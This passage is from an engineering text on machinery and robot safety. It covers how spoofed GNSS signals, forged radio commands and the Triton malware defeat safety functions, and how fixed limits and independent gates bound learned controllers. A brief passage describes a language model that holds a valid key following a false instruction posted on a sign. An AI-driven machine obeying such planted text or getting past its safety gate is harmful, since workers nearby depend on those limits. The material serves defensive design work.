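Designers have more influence over ambiguous commands than over ambiguous scenes, because they choose which commands a machine accepts. For example, a button that only lowers the load needs no interpretation. Section 1.2.2 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation requires that people can clearly identify controls and operate them without ambiguity, and that each control moves in a way consistent with its effect. If one control can perform several actions, the machine must clearly display which one it is about to perform and, where necessary, ask for confirmation.

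The rule fits a joystick whose function depends on a selector switch, but a microphone raises the same problem on a larger scale because it can trigger any action the robot can perform. The display should show the robot's interpretation of the command. If a worker says "put it down" and the screen shows "Put it down?", the worker will confirm and the ambiguity remains. Showing "Lower the casting onto the left pallet" gives the worker a chance to notice a mistake. A light projected onto the pallet would show the location more directly.

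Too many confirmations have the same effect as too many stops, since people learn to press "yes" without reading. Confirmation is most useful when one interpretation is dangerous and the other is not, such as when lowering a load near people, but it should never delay a stop.

To address ambiguous authority, the Regulation requires a mode selector that can be locked in each position, with one mode per position. The technician can then turn the selector to set-up, remove the key and take it into the cell. If the control system loses its record of the mode, for example after a power failure, it should default to the most restrictive one until someone selects a mode.

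### Different sensors and a stop word

Ambiguous perception calls for sensors that don't all confuse the same things. Two identical cameras side by side will both show the glove but not the hand inside it. A pressure-sensitive mat behind the bin detects whether someone is there, whatever the glove looks like. A thermal camera may detect the hand's warmth, but a thick glove can hide that warmth, and a recently removed glove may still be warm.

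The rule for combining the sensors matters as much as the choice of sensors. Suppose each of two sensors misses 1% of people and gives a false alarm on 1% of picks, and their errors are independent.

| Rule | Missed people | Needless stops per hour at 600 picks |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 6 |
| Stop if either detects someone | 0.01% | about 12 |
| Stop only if both detect someone | about 2% | about 0.06 |

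Stopping when either sensor detects someone gives much better protection but doubles the needless stops, which gives people more reason to disable the system. Requiring both sensors to agree nearly eliminates needless stops but misses twice as many people. A designer can soften this trade-off by making the arm slow to a speed at which contact would do no harm when one sensor detects someone, and stop when both do. This works only if the slow movement is safe in both situations.

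For spoken commands, a designer can reserve one stop word that needs no interpretation. A small program separate from the language model detects only that word and triggers a protective stop, in which the arm always halts and keeps hold of its load. The program also stops the arm when somebody says "don't stop yet", which is acceptable if it happens rarely.

"Stop", along with its equivalents in the other languages people in the factory speak, is a better stop word than an unusual code word. A code word would cause fewer needless stops, but a frightened visitor will not know it. The stop word can supplement the emergency stop button but cannot replace it, because speech recognition can miss a word in the noise of a press shop and someone who is hurt may be unable to speak clearly. Stopping the machine also does not free a trapped sleeve, so a person who shouts "stop" and means "let go" still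 needs a separate release command that shows whether the gripper will drop its load.

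## Spoofed inputs and attacks on the safety function

Ambiguous inputs arise by chance, but someone who spoofs an input to halt a production line or injure a colleague can choose both the false input and when it arrives. Performance Levels (PLs) and safety margins are based on unintentional errors.

### Random failures and deliberate ones

A PL or SIL limits the rate of dangerous failures, but attacks have no steady rate to estimate. CENELEC's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft European standard on protecting machines against tampering, is based on the premise that nobody can predict the probability of a malicious attempt. Under the draft, manufacturers are to assess the risk only by its impact on functional safety.

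Duplicate channels also help much less against an attacker than against random failures. The earlier calculation for two speed channels assumed that 2% of random failures hit both together. When a false satellite signal shifts the positions reported by two receivers by the same amount, the share of errors that hit both is close to 100%. The receivers agree, and a self-test finds nothing because neither is broken.

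An attacker can also choose when a failure happens. If somebody is within reach of the bin-picking arm 1% of the time, a brief random failure has a 1% chance of happening while they are there, but an attacker who can see the arm can always wait until somebody is within reach.

Improving a safety function from PL d to PL e does little to protect it from spoofed inputs. The better hardware fails less often, but it still accepts false commands and measurements. IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2023), a technical specification usually cited as TS 63074, notes that security threats can affect the integrity of a safety function. A PL calculated for random and systematic faults is valid only if nobody tampers with the function or its inputs.

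### Four kinds of attack

Attacks differ in which part of the safety argument they break.

| Attack | Example | Guarantee lost | Remaining protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forged command | A false "forward" message to a truck | The command came from the driver | The truck's own scanner and speed limit |
| Falsified measurement | A satellite position that is 40 metres off | The machine is where its safety controller places it | Limits that use other measurements |
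| Blocked signal | Interference on the truck's radio link | Commands and measurements arrive in time | An automatic stop, if standing still is safe |
| Altered safety software | A higher stored speed limit | The envelope is the one the manufacturer assessed | Guards, mechanical stops and separate circuits |

A forged command leaves the safety envelope intact, so a driverless truck with a working scanner still stops for a person in its path. A radio-controlled crane usually has no scanner, and the people below the load depend on the operator's eyesight, so a forged command can remove their only protection.

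If an attacker falsifies a measurement, the safety controller still checks it against the limit, but it is checking a wrong value. Altered software is worse because it can change the limit for every later movement. A checksum detects accidental changes to the stored limits, but anyone who can rewrite both the limits and the checksum can make them match. A digital signature gives stronger protection, as long as the attacker does not have the secret signing key.

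### A false position at the geofence

The machine in the earlier geofence example starts to react 33 metres before the boundary, which leaves 30 metres for reacting and braking and 3 metres for position error.

Suppose a false satellite signal makes the reported position lag 40 metres behind the true one. When the reported distance to the boundary is 33 metres, the true distance is

33 − 40 = −7 m

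The machine is already 7 metres outside when it begins to react. It needs another 30 metres to stop, so it comes to rest 37 metres outside.

Every check passes. Both receivers report the same position with a small estimated error, the safety controller reacts within 0.5 seconds, and the brakes work as specified. The log would even show the machine stopping 3 metres inside the boundary.

A margin of 70 metres would be enough for this offset, but it would not fit on both sides of a field 100 metres wide, and an offset of 60 metres would defeat it. Engineers can set a margin for unintentional errors by measuring how far a position is likely to be off, but this does not work for a falsified signal because the attacker chooses the error.

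### When the gate shares a sensor with the policy

Suppose a learned controller drives a machine and a gate checks each action. If both use the same satellite receiver, a spoofed signal can make both place the machine 40 metres behind its true position. The controller then proposes driving on, and the gate allows it because its braking calculation, though correct for the false position, shows enough room to stop.

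The same can happen with the bin-picking arm. If an old image replaces the live one, the policy and a gate that uses the same camera may both treat the space behind the bin as empty while a worker is crouching there. A more accurate gate would make the same mistake, because the worker is not in the old image.

Wan and colleagues' bound on the risk of a gate includes Γ, the probability that the true state lies outside the range the gate treats as possible. During a spoofing attack, Γ can be close to 1, in which case the theorem still holds but the bound gives no useful assurance.

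A related problem arises when a system uses the same learned model, which predicts the consequences of a robot's actions, both to choose actions and to evaluate them. *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), warns that shared representations and data create common-mode failure, its term for common-cause failure. A model's evaluation of a policy counts as evidence only if the model is sufficiently independent of that policy. Independence matters for accidental errors too, but an attacker can deliberately look for an input that misleads both the model and the policy.

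A second camera may not make the gate independent of the policy, because both cameras may send their images over the same network, or the gate and the policy may use the same map to interpret them. A designer has to trace each of the gate's inputs back to its physical source and check whether one person with access to one component could falsify it for both the gate and the policy. A laser scanner wired directly to the safety controller passes this check much more easily than another program that reads the policy's video stream.

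### Radio remote controls

The security company Trend Micro (2019) studied the radio controls that operators use for cranes, drills and mining machines. The company examined products from seven widely used manufacturers and found three basic failings: codes that did not change between messages, weak or missing cryptography, and unprotected software.

The researchers took control of tower cranes, industrial cranes and mobile hoists at real production sites, according to TrendAI's *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers*, the company's own summary of the work. They could also switch a machine on after its operator had issued an emergency stop. The latching emergency stop described earlier depends on restricting release and restart to an authorised person, but these controls accepted commands from anyone who could imitate the transmitter.

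The controls had safety features, such as pairing between transmitter and receiver, passcodes, and virtual fences that disable the control when it is out of range. Their designers meant these features to prevent mix-ups and accidents, not to resist an attacker. The researchers judged garage door remotes more secure, because those changed their codes with each use.

US government advisories record fixes by four manufacturers. ICS-CERT's *Telecrane F25 Series* and CISA's *Hetronic Nova-M* concern controls that used fixed codes, so the receiver could not distinguish a new command from a copy of an old one. CISA's *GAIN Electronic Co. Ltd SAGA1-L Series* adds that an attacker could pair a device without human involvement. CISA's *SHUN HU Technology JUUKO Industrial Radio Remote Control* covers forged commands in two more models.

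| Product | Advisory | Fix |
|---|---|---|
| Telecrane F25 | October 2018 | Firmware 00.0A |
| GAIN SAGA1-L8B | October 2018 | Firmware A0.10 |
| Hetronic Nova-M | January 2019 | New firmware for transmitters and receivers |
| Juuko K-800 and K-808 | October 2020 | New firmware |

Trend Micro sells security products, so it had a commercial interest in alarming results, but the manufacturers' fixes confirm that these weaknesses were real. The study does not show how often criminals use them. According to each advisory, no known public exploit specifically targeted the product at the time.

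A fix also protects a machine only if its owner installs it. TrendAI reports that the researchers found controls in use for more than 15 years, and that some owners avoid updates because installing them interrupts work. A control sold in 2018 with the old firmware could still be in use in 2033.

### The 2017 attack on safety controllers

In 2017, attackers used malware known as Triton to reach the safety controllers of a petrochemical plant in the Middle East. These controllers have the same role as the safety controller on the bin-picking arm. They measure pressures and temperatures in a chemical process and shut it down when a value exceeds its limit.

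The security company FireEye described the attack in a December 2017 report. The attackers had gained remote access to a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers, and tried to use it to reprogram them. Some controllers then entered a failed safe state and shut the process down, which prompted the owner to investigate. FireEye traced the shutdown to a check that compared the program code in the controllers' redundant processors and found a mismatch.

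In this case redundancy revealed the tampering, but probably only because the attackers made a mistake. Comparing processors detects only differences between them, so it would not have detected a harmful program that ran correctly on all of them. The controllers' reliability rating offered no protection either, because they were designed to accept changes from the workstation that sent them.

In an indictment made public in 2022, the US Department of Justice accused an employee of a Russian defence research institute of taking part in the attack. The department alleged that the malware was meant to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal, and that the attack caused two automatic emergency shutdowns. These are allegations, not court findings, but the account of the shutdowns is consistent with FireEye's.

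Each controller had a key switch on its front that determined whether anyone could change its program. FireEye advises using the programming position only for scheduled work, but the switch was in that position during the attack. This protection depended on somebody turning the key back.

### Interference with satellite positioning

Satellite positioning signals are very weak when they reach the ground, so interference can block them over a wide area. Most of the evidence comes from aviation and shipping, where crews report interference. In June 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency and the airline association IATA reported that losses of these signals on aircraft rose by 220% between 2021 and 2024.

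In May 2025 the container ship *MSC Antonia* ran aground in the Red Sea, and the maritime data company Windward considered satellite jamming the likely cause. In August 2025 a drone crashed in a field in south-eastern Estonia. The head of the country's Internal Security Service said it might be a Ukrainian drone that was aimed at targets in Russia and pushed off course by Russian jamming.

Both explanations were early assessments, and neither machine relied on a geofence to protect workers. But the interference may not have been aimed at the ship or the drone. A driverless tractor or mining truck near a conflict zone can lose its position in the same way, so its manufacturer cannot dismiss interference just because nobody has a reason to attack the farm or mine.

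### False stops

If a machine stops whenever it cannot confirm that moving is safe, an attacker can stop it by disrupting or spoofing its inputs. Interference on a truck's radio link triggers the passive stop, and a false obstacle in front of its scanner triggers a protective stop. If each stop takes five minutes to clear, twelve stops an hour keep the truck stationary.

The radio controls also had this weakness. CISA notes that an attacker could hold the controlled load in a permanent "stop" state. A crane's load could then be left hanging over a road or workplace, with the operator unable to lower or move it.

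A false stop can be dangerous on a railway. American freight trains carry a device on the last wagon that receives brake commands by radio from the locomotive. According to CISA's *End-of-Train and Head-of-Train Remote Linking Protocol (Update C)* of September 2025, these messages contain a checksum but lack adequate authentication, so an attacker could forge a brake command and stop the train suddenly, or make the brakes fail.

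CISA knew of no public exploitation of this weakness, which an attacker cannot use over the internet. But it affects all versions of the protocol, and the rail industry is still working on replacement equipment. Siemens, one of the manufacturers, plans no software fix because the fault is in the protocol itself.

Repeated stops can also wear down a machine's protection. In the earlier example, one stop a minute raised the contactor's rate of dangerous failures above the limit for PL d. The humanoid that falls once in every thousand stops would fall about every 17 hours if somebody triggered a stop every minute.

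If outsiders can trigger a machine's safety stop, making each stop less harmful is usually better than making the machine harder to stop, which would create a worse problem. A truck can slow down at the first sign of interference and drive to a nearby bay, relying on its own scanner for protection. A crane can have a wired control for lowering the load when its radio link is blocked. A stop that outsiders can trigger has to be safe even at the worst possible moment, for instance when a legged robot is carrying a crate down a ramp, although designers usually treat stops as rare events.

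### Authentication and fresh commands

The error-detection code in a radio message does not protect against forgery, because anyone can calculate it for their own message. In the earlier formula for undetected errors, R is the probability that a corrupted message passes the check. It can be as low as 10⁻¹⁴ for random corruption, but it is close to 1 for a deliberate forgery.

An authentication code is calculated from the message and a secret key:

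tag = MAC(key, message)

The receiver performs the same calculation and rejects the message if the tags differ. With a 64-bit tag, someone without the key has one chance in about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ of guessing correctly.

An authentication tag does not by itself stop anyone from resending a recorded message, since the recording includes a valid tag. The tag must therefore also cover a counter or a timestamp, and the receiver must reject any value that it has already accepted or that is too old. An attacker may still be able to delay a command within the age limit. If a truck moving at 2 metres per second accepts commands up to 0.5 seconds old, it may travel 1 metre before acting on a delayed one. The clock also needs protection, because if the truck sets it from satellite signals, false signals could affect both the truck's estimated position and its check that commands are recent.

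Keys have to be managed for as long as the machine is in use, which may be decades. If every control of one model has the same key, one stolen unit exposes them all. Giving each control its own key avoids this, but a technician then needs a secure way to pair a replacement when a control breaks during a night shift.

Authentication also makes stop commands harder to design. Anyone in the factory, whether a guest or the machine's operator, should be able to press a wired emergency stop button without authenticating. A radio receiver can require authentication for every message and stop the machine when valid messages cease. This prevents forged stop commands, but anyone who blocks the link can still stop the machine.

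Authentication shows that a command's sender has valid credentials, but the command may be unsafe. An authorised driver can make a mistake, and a thief can use a stolen transmitter. If a language model with a valid key sends commands to the truck and follows a false instruction that someone has posted on a sign, its command will carry a correct tag. In the 2017 attack, the changes also came through an authorised workstation. An authenticated command still has to pass the same scanner, speed limit and gate as any other.

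### Independent positions and separate networks

A second source of position can turn an error of unknown size back into one with a limit. Suppose the machine at the geofence also calculates its position from wheel rotation and fixed landmarks, with an error of at most 2 metres. It stops if this position and the satellite position differ by more than 5 metres. Any satellite position it accepts is then wrong by at most 7 metres, and the margin becomes

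M = 30 + 7 = 37 m

That is only 4 metres more than before. The 40-metre offset would cause a disagreement of at least 38 metres and stop the machine.

The calculation holds only if the second position is independent. Navigation software often uses satellite positions to correct drift in wheel and inertial measurements, so a false satellite signal can shift both positions together. Without these corrections, the drift accumulates. If the wheel measurements drift by 1% of the distance travelled, the machine reaches its permitted error of 2 metres after 200 metres and needs another landmark.

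Receivers can also authenticate some satellite signals. Galileo, the EU's satellite system, has offered authenticated navigation messages since July 2025. This makes it harder to forge a message, but the receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, which the authentication does not fully protect. Authentication also does not help when interference blocks the signal.

The main remedy for altered software is separation. The safety controller can send its status to the factory network without accepting any changes from it, so nobody can raise v_max without a key and physical access. With this separation, an attacker who takes over the computer that runs the policy may make the arm drop castings or stand idle, but cannot make it exceed its speed limit.

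Complete separation is hard to sustain. IEC notes that remote access has become the standard way for suppliers to maintain industrial systems, and that office and factory networks are increasingly connected. Technicians also bring laptops and memory sticks. A machine whose permitted areas change during operation needs data from outside the safety controller, such as the location of a worker refilling a bin. Each connection may be justified, but it is also a path to the safety function that the manufacturer has to protect.

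### Security standards for machinery

IEC 62443, the main series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones with similar security needs and controls the connections between them. Its security levels, from 1 to 4, describe the attacker a system should withstand, from someone who causes a breach by accident to a group with extensive resources. A performance level (PL) describes how rarely a function fails when no one is attacking it. A safety controller needs both a security level and a PL, because neither can be derived from the other.

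IEC TS 63074 applies the parts of this series that matter for safety functions. It covers multi-factor authentication, network architecture, portable devices, wireless links and remote access, among other measures. These measures need some adaptation for safety. For example, locking an account after several wrong passwords must never prevent someone from stopping a robot. TS 63074 excludes deliberate changes to wiring and components. It also excludes physically bypassing a safeguard, for example by taping over a sensor, which falls under other standards such as ISO 14119.

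IDEC lists a new cybersecurity clause in Part 2 of ISO 10218, the robot safety standard. The clause matters because a well-protected robot may be installed on a poorly protected network.

In the EU, Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation will require manufacturers to ensure that connecting another device to a machine, directly or remotely, creates no hazard. Manufacturers must also identify the software and data critical for meeting the safety requirements and protect them against accidental and intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety software is installed and collect evidence of any intervention in its software, legitimate or not.

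A fixed envelope makes this duty easier to meet. When safety does not depend on the learned policy, the critical data may be a short list of limits and a small program that enforces them. If the policy performs a safety function, the manufacturer must also protect its weights, a file of perhaps several gigabytes that changes with every retraining.

Section 1.1.9 does not clearly cover a false satellite signal, which neither changes the software nor connects to the machine in the ordinary sense. Section 1.2.1(a) fits better. It requires control systems, where appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, to withstand external influences, including "reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts from third parties". Manufacturers will probably disagree about what is foreseeable. After the published advisories, the maker of a crane control could hardly argue that a forged command was unforeseeable.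 The maker of a weeding robot has a better case that its machine need not withstand a military jammer, but interference can spread far beyond its target, so the robot should at least stop safely when it can no longer determine its position.

CENELEC is developing the standard EN 50742 to support both sections. Stein and Sonnenburg (2025) explain in *Combating vulnerabilities with standards* that the standard should suit products from cordless screwdrivers to machine tools. The draft therefore offers two routes, one for manufacturers who already work with IEC 62443 and one for those who do not. According to IBF Solutions, the text has since reached the final draft stage.

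The draft also states that vulnerabilities cannot create new hazards. This is true in that the moving arm was dangerous before anyone attacked it. But an attacker can cause combinations of events that the risk assessment treated as too unlikely to matter, such as a raised speed limit and a disabled scanner. A manufacturer who reuses the old list of hazards should therefore also reconsider their probabilities.

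The draft does not address the role of the user or apply to machinery installed before its publication, so the security of radio controls already in service will still depend on their owners.

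## Should fixed limits bound learned controllers?

The case for placing fixed limits around a learned controller rests on five premises:

- Testing alone cannot show that the controller is safe enough.
- Engineers can express the hazards as limits on quantities that a machine can measure.
- The machine always has a safe fallback.
- The gate's inputs are trustworthy and independent of the controller's.
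- The limits cost an acceptable amount of performance, and users do not disable them.

If testing could show that a policy is safe, the limits would be unnecessary. If any of the other premises is false, people still need protection, but fixed limits may not provide it.

### How much testing would be enough

Suppose a manufacturer wants to show by testing alone that the bin-picking policy fails dangerously less than once in ten million hours, the upper limit for PL e. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). To claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is below λ, the manufacturer needs this probability to be at most 5%, so

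t = ln(20)/λ ≈ 3/λ

For λ = 10⁻⁷ per hour, this means about 30 million hours without a dangerous failure, or 3,400 years of continuous running. One failure during the test would raise the requirement to about 47 million hours.

| Rate to demonstrate | Failure-free hours | One arm | 1,000 arms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ per hour (limit for PL b) | 300,000 | 34 years | 12 days |
| 10⁻⁶ per hour (limit for PL d) | 3 million | 340 years | 4 months |
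| 10⁻⁷ per hour (limit for PL e) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 3.4 years |

The task looks feasible with a large fleet only if every arm runs the same policy throughout. If the manufacturer retrains the policy every month, 1,000 arms collect about 730,000 hours with each version. Even with no failures, that is only enough to show a failure rate below 4 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is four times the limit for PL d.

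The test hours must also resemble the conditions in which the arm could hurt someone. Hours spent behind a fence provide little evidence about how the arm behaves near people. If the manufacturer removes the fence to collect that evidence, the workers become test subjects. A fixed envelope can protect them during the testing, so fleet testing works better alongside the envelope than in place of it.

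Public trials of humanoids are still very short. Exame's *Robôs humanoides entram na mira da Nvidia com novo sistema de segurança* (2026) reports that HMND 01, a robot made by the British company Humanoid, worked autonomously for more than eight hours in a Siemens electronics factory and completed over 90% of its tasks. Eight hours without a dangerous failure would only rule out rates above about one every 2.7 hours.

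Simulation is much faster. Ten thousand simulated arms running at ten times real speed would complete 30 million hours in under two weeks. But physics simulators reproduce contact and motion only approximately, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of robots that improve themselves. If oily castings sometimes stick to the real gripper and the simulator does not model oil, more simulated hours will not reveal the problem.

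A learned simulator's accuracy also depends on its training data and on how well it generalises. Wang and colleagues warn that realistic images can hide errors in cause and effect, and that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Simulation is therefore much better at finding dangerous behaviour than at showing that none remains.

Nobody tests a safety controller for 3,400 years either. Engineers calculate its failure rate from data on its parts and from the way its two channels check each other, which they can do because they know how the parts combine. They have no comparable way to calculate a policy's failure rate from its weights. *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) notes that the techniques in IEC 61508 do not handle software whose internal workings engineers cannot analyse, and that statistical evaluation of safety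 software remains controversial. Better methods for analysing trained networks would weaken this premise.

The premise is also weaker for machines that can do little harm. Testing a fleet of 1,000 small, slow arms could show in less than two weeks that they meet the PL b limit, if the test conditions match their later use. Testing alone cannot realistically replace fixed limits for a fast arm or a heavy mobile machine.

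### Hazards that physical limits miss

A robot handing someone a knife can cut them without exceeding any speed or force limit. Pressing with 5 newtons through a rubber pad of 4 square centimetres is harmless, but the same force through half a square millimetre of blade produces 800 times the pressure. Even if the robot stands still with the blade pointing outwards, the person can supply the force that cuts them by closing a hand around it.

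Boiling water creates a different problem. Suppose an arm carries an open pot, 20 centimetres wide, at 1 metre per second and then makes a protective stop at 4 metres per second squared. The surface of the water tilts by

θ = arctan(a/g) = arctan(4/9.81) ≈ 22°

The water rises by about 4 centimetres at the front edge, and sloshing can raise it further. If the pot is nearly full, a stop meant to protect a bystander may spill water and scald them. Braking at 1 metre per second squared would reduce the tilt to about 6°, but the braking distance would grow from 12.5 to 50 centimetres, so the arm would have to stay further away from people.

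Once engineers have identified such hazards, they can often turn them into measurable limits. They can limit the pot's tilt and acceleration and set different contact limits for different tools. Römer and colleagues allowed 265 times less energy for a fork near a person's face than for contact with a hand that could move away. They could set these limits because they knew in advance which object the robot would hold and which part of the body it would approach.

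The integrator of a factory robot cell can control these conditions, because they know which parts and tools the arm will handle and can put a guard over a blade or a lid on a pot. A household robot may pick up anything in the kitchen. Limits on its motion also don't cover harm that happens after it has finished moving, such as when a child pulls down a pot that the robot left within reach.

Brad Porter, head of the robot maker Cobot, argues that robots need not put much energy into their surroundings, according to Mint. His company's wheeled robots move at walking speed and have a limited grip, which greatly reduces the harm from collisions and crushing. Those hazards remain important, and limits on speed and separation could plausibly have prevented an accident Mint mentions, in which a humanoid kicked a small child during a performance in China. But a slow, weak robot can still spill boiling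 water on someone. The premise therefore holds for most of the harm a robot can do with its own motion, but much less often for harm that depends on what it carries or leaves behind.

### A safe fallback and independent inputs

Whether a machine has a safe fallback depends largely on design choices made before training. A bolted-down arm can usually stop safely, and designers can make a wheeled base stable enough to do the same, but a legged robot may need its learned balance controller to reach the ground safely.

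Whether stopping is safe also depends on the task. A care robot that stops while lifting a patient out of bed leaves the patient suspended in the air. Defenders of fixed limits can reply that a robot should begin a movement only if it can safely interrupt it at every point. This is sound, but it restricts what the robot may do, since the care robot may then lift the patient only if a verified program can lower them from every height.

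The question is harder for a damaged aircraft, because a fallback designed for an intact one might fail while a learned controller might still cope. Ladkin describes a modified F-15 fighter that NASA flew in the early 2000s. When some control surfaces were unavailable, a neural network interpreted the pilot's intent and used a different combination of surfaces and engine thrust. However, the network was not the only protection in NASA's tests, which had a human pilot on board and took place over a sparsely populated desert.

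There is good reason to give a gate its own sensor, because ambiguous or spoofed inputs can mislead both the gate and the policy when they rely on one camera. A speed limit that uses the joint encoders, for example, still works when the camera image is wrong. An opponent might object that a gate adds little if it shares the policy's camera, but removing the gate would let the policy act on the same false image without any limit.

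### Lost performance and disabled safeguards

How much limits reduce performance depends on the task and the design. Römer and colleagues' gate barely changed the success rate on a real arm. With nobody in the workspace, the motion planner in their system shortened a sorting task from 25.2 to 21.7 seconds because it calculated a faster movement through the same points. In the battery-recycling simulation, however, holding the arm still after each rejection cut the success rate by two thirds.

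According to NVIDIA, autonomous warehouse forklifts may slow to a crawl or stop inside truck trailers because their sensors mistake cargo and trailer walls for obstacles. NVIDIA sells a remedy, so it has an interest in stressing the problem, but the explanation is plausible because trailer walls are always close to the forklift.

People may disable limits that interfere with their work, and not only on the factory floor. In March 2018 an experimental Uber car hit and killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to Ladkin, the car's software detected her but kept reclassifying her in the five seconds before the collision. Volvo had built an automatic braking system into the car, but Uber's developers had replaced it with their own, which braked only a fraction of a second before impact. Volvo's system might not have saved her, but disabling it removed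 a safeguard that did not depend on Uber's software.

Designers can reduce the temptation by building a limit into the motor drives, where nobody can switch it off during a shift, and by training the policy with the limit in place. A policy that has learned to work below 0.25 metres per second near people will seldom exceed that speed and trigger a stop. Such training does not prevent the needless stops in the trailer, because the sensors cause them.

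### Limits that go stale

A good limit can become wrong when the workplace changes. Suppose an integrator places the boundary of the arm's workspace 30 centimetres from a walkway. Six months later the factory moves the walkway half a metre closer to the arm. The tool can now reach 20 centimetres into the walkway, because the safety controller still enforces the old boundary. Worn brakes, a longer gripper or a new group of users can also make a limit wrong.

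Engineers can still correct a fixed limit after a new assessment, because it depends on stated values that a technician can measure again, such as the position of the walkway and the deceleration of the brakes. A learned policy can also become outdated, since its training data describe the old workplace, and its assumptions are much harder to find.

Somebody still has to notice the change and order the measurement. *ARC-2* (2026), a paper on continuous compliance, cites work on dynamic safety cases, which are documented arguments that a system is safe, updated as evidence from operation comes in. For the arm, this could mean recording the stopping distance every week and taking the arm out of service if the distance exceeds the assumed value. Brake wear is easier to check automatically than changes to a walkway, so the factory also needs a rule that no one may alter the layout without reviewing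 the limits.

### Limits that adapt to context

Letting limits change during operation is another way to keep them from being outdated or needlessly strict. According to an article in Mint, Samuel Reeves, chief executive of FORT Robotics, said a robot should have information about a person's location and pose that is reliable enough to base safety decisions on.

If the adjustment follows a fixed rule, such as slowing a robot arm when a person approaches, engineers can verify the rule before use. Verification is much harder if the machine uses its own data to revise the rule, as the learned gate that Huriot and colleagues tested does.

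Their gate updates a tolerance α_t after every step:

α_(t+1) = α_t + κ(α − err_t)

Here err_t is 1 if the gate's last safety estimate was too optimistic and 0 otherwise, α is the long-run error rate the user accepts, and κ controls the speed of adjustment. A lower tolerance gives a wider safety margin. In the first experiment, α was 0.2 and κ was 0.05, so one error lowered the tolerance by 0.04, and it took four accurate estimates, each raising it by 0.01, to reverse that.

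The theorem behind the method also limits how far the average error rate over T steps can differ from α:

|average error − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + κ)/(Tκ)

If the starting tolerance α₁ is 0.2, the difference after 600 steps is at most 2.8 percentage points. After 20 steps the bound is 85 percentage points, which is too loose to be useful. At ten steps a second, 20 steps take two seconds, and a collision can easily happen in that time. The gate also uses early errors as feedback to become more cautious, which is acceptable in the team's simulations but not when each error could injure somebody.

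To certify such a gate, a manufacturer would have to show that every threshold it could reach is safe. A fixed minimum margin would make this much easier, because the learned adjustment could widen the margin but never reduce it below the assessed minimum.

### Learned perception in the safety function

NVIDIA goes further and argues that conventional safety no longer works when robots work outside cages. On 22 June 2026 it announced Halos for Robotics, which combines computing hardware and software for robot safety. According to NVIDIA (2026), the first company to use it is Agility, which makes the robot Digit.

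NVIDIA's most detailed example uses cameras mounted around a loading area:

1. A learned vision system detects and tracks people and forklifts.
2. A monitor checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and images unlike the training data.
3. Another program combines the reports from several cameras and discards those that are uncertain or too old.
4. A simple program on a physically separate part of the chip decides whether to stop the forklift, change its speed or suspend some of its onboard safety functions.

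If the forklift is inside the trailer and the cameras detect nobody in the loading area, the system suspends the forklift's onboard protection. Safety engineers call this muting. The protection comes back on when a worker enters the area or the monitor reports a problem with the images.

Muting is common in conventional installations, such as when a light curtain has to let a pallet through. But ISO 13849-1 requires that the muting function not reduce the safety of the function it suspends. If one worker an hour entered the loading area while the forklift's protection was off, and the cameras missed one worker in 1,000, the system would fail to restore the protection at a rate of 10⁻³ per hour, a thousand times the limit for PL d. NVIDIA's description doesn't include a miss rate, so the actual failure rate can't be checked against that limit.

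A confidence threshold that discards uncertain reports prevents needless stops, but it leaves the forklift unprotected if a discarded report concerned a worker entering the area. A late report has the same effect unless the monitor treats the delay as a fault. When protection is muted, it is safer to restore it at any sign of a person. The monitor for unfamiliar images does not remove the problem, because the vision system may also miss a worker in an image that looks normal.

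The same cameras carry much less risk if they can only add restrictions. The forklift's own scanner still operates when the cameras miss a worker, and the forklift responds earlier to every worker they detect. This would improve safety at blind corners but would not make the forklift faster inside the trailer.

The evidence for certification is at an early stage. TÜV Rheinland has inspected the safety concept for the trailer example, which is less than certifying a finished product. NVIDIA runs a laboratory that inspects how other companies integrate its components, and an outside agency must then certify the complete system. The laboratory is accredited, but NVIDIA owns it and supplies the platform its customers use. NVIDIA also reports that it holds convenor roles for IEC 61508 and the planned TS 22440, which certifiers may use to judge such systems.

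A different design keeps learned perception out of the safety function. In *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), a model predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result, while an independent, conventional system handles the emergency shutdown. The paper assigns the model to level D of TR 5469, for AI that has no effect on the safety function. Operators could still rely on a wrong prediction, but that prediction cannot prevent the shutdown.

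### Ladkin's critique of TR 5469

Anyone who wants to certify a learned safety function will probably start from TR 5469, but Ladkin doubts that its description of AI fits learned controllers. The report often treats an AI system as a model, which represents knowledge, combined with an algorithm, which uses that knowledge to produce an output such as a prediction. It suggests that engineers can often assess the algorithm as they would ordinary software.

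Ladkin compares this description with adaptive flight control, in which a neural network receives information about the aircraft and its surroundings and sends commands to the actuators. The network does not query a separate store of knowledge. Because it determines how the aircraft behaves, it cannot resemble a software library that has little information about the application. Ladkin concludes that TR 5469 does not adequately address the functional safety of such controllers.

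Ladkin's argument depends on how one separates the model from the algorithm. For the bin-picking policy a = π_θ(o), one could treat the weights θ as the model and the program that multiplies the inputs by those weights as the algorithm. The policy then fits the description fairly well. He also acknowledges that TR 5469 gives a prediction as only one example of an output, and that he did not examine others.

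Ladkin's main concern still holds. On this reading, engineers can assess the program as ordinary software, but conventional methods do not cover the weights, which determine whether the arm moves safely. TR 5469 also leaves "model" and "algorithm" undefined, so two assessors could divide the same system differently. The report is not binding, but Ladkin notes that courts may treat such documents as evidence of good professional practice.

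He proposes judging learned components by their accuracy and by whether they can give a traceable justification for their answers. An adaptive controller would have to be accurate for every input within its operating range, which raises the problem of testing again. His critique does not undermine fixed limits, since he writes that any safety functions for such a controller must sit between it and the actuators, where a gate belongs.

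### Semantic constraints

Semantic constraints, such as "keep the blade pointed away from people" or "do not carry hot liquid over a child", depend on what an object is or what a situation means. They address hazards that speed and force limits do not cover.

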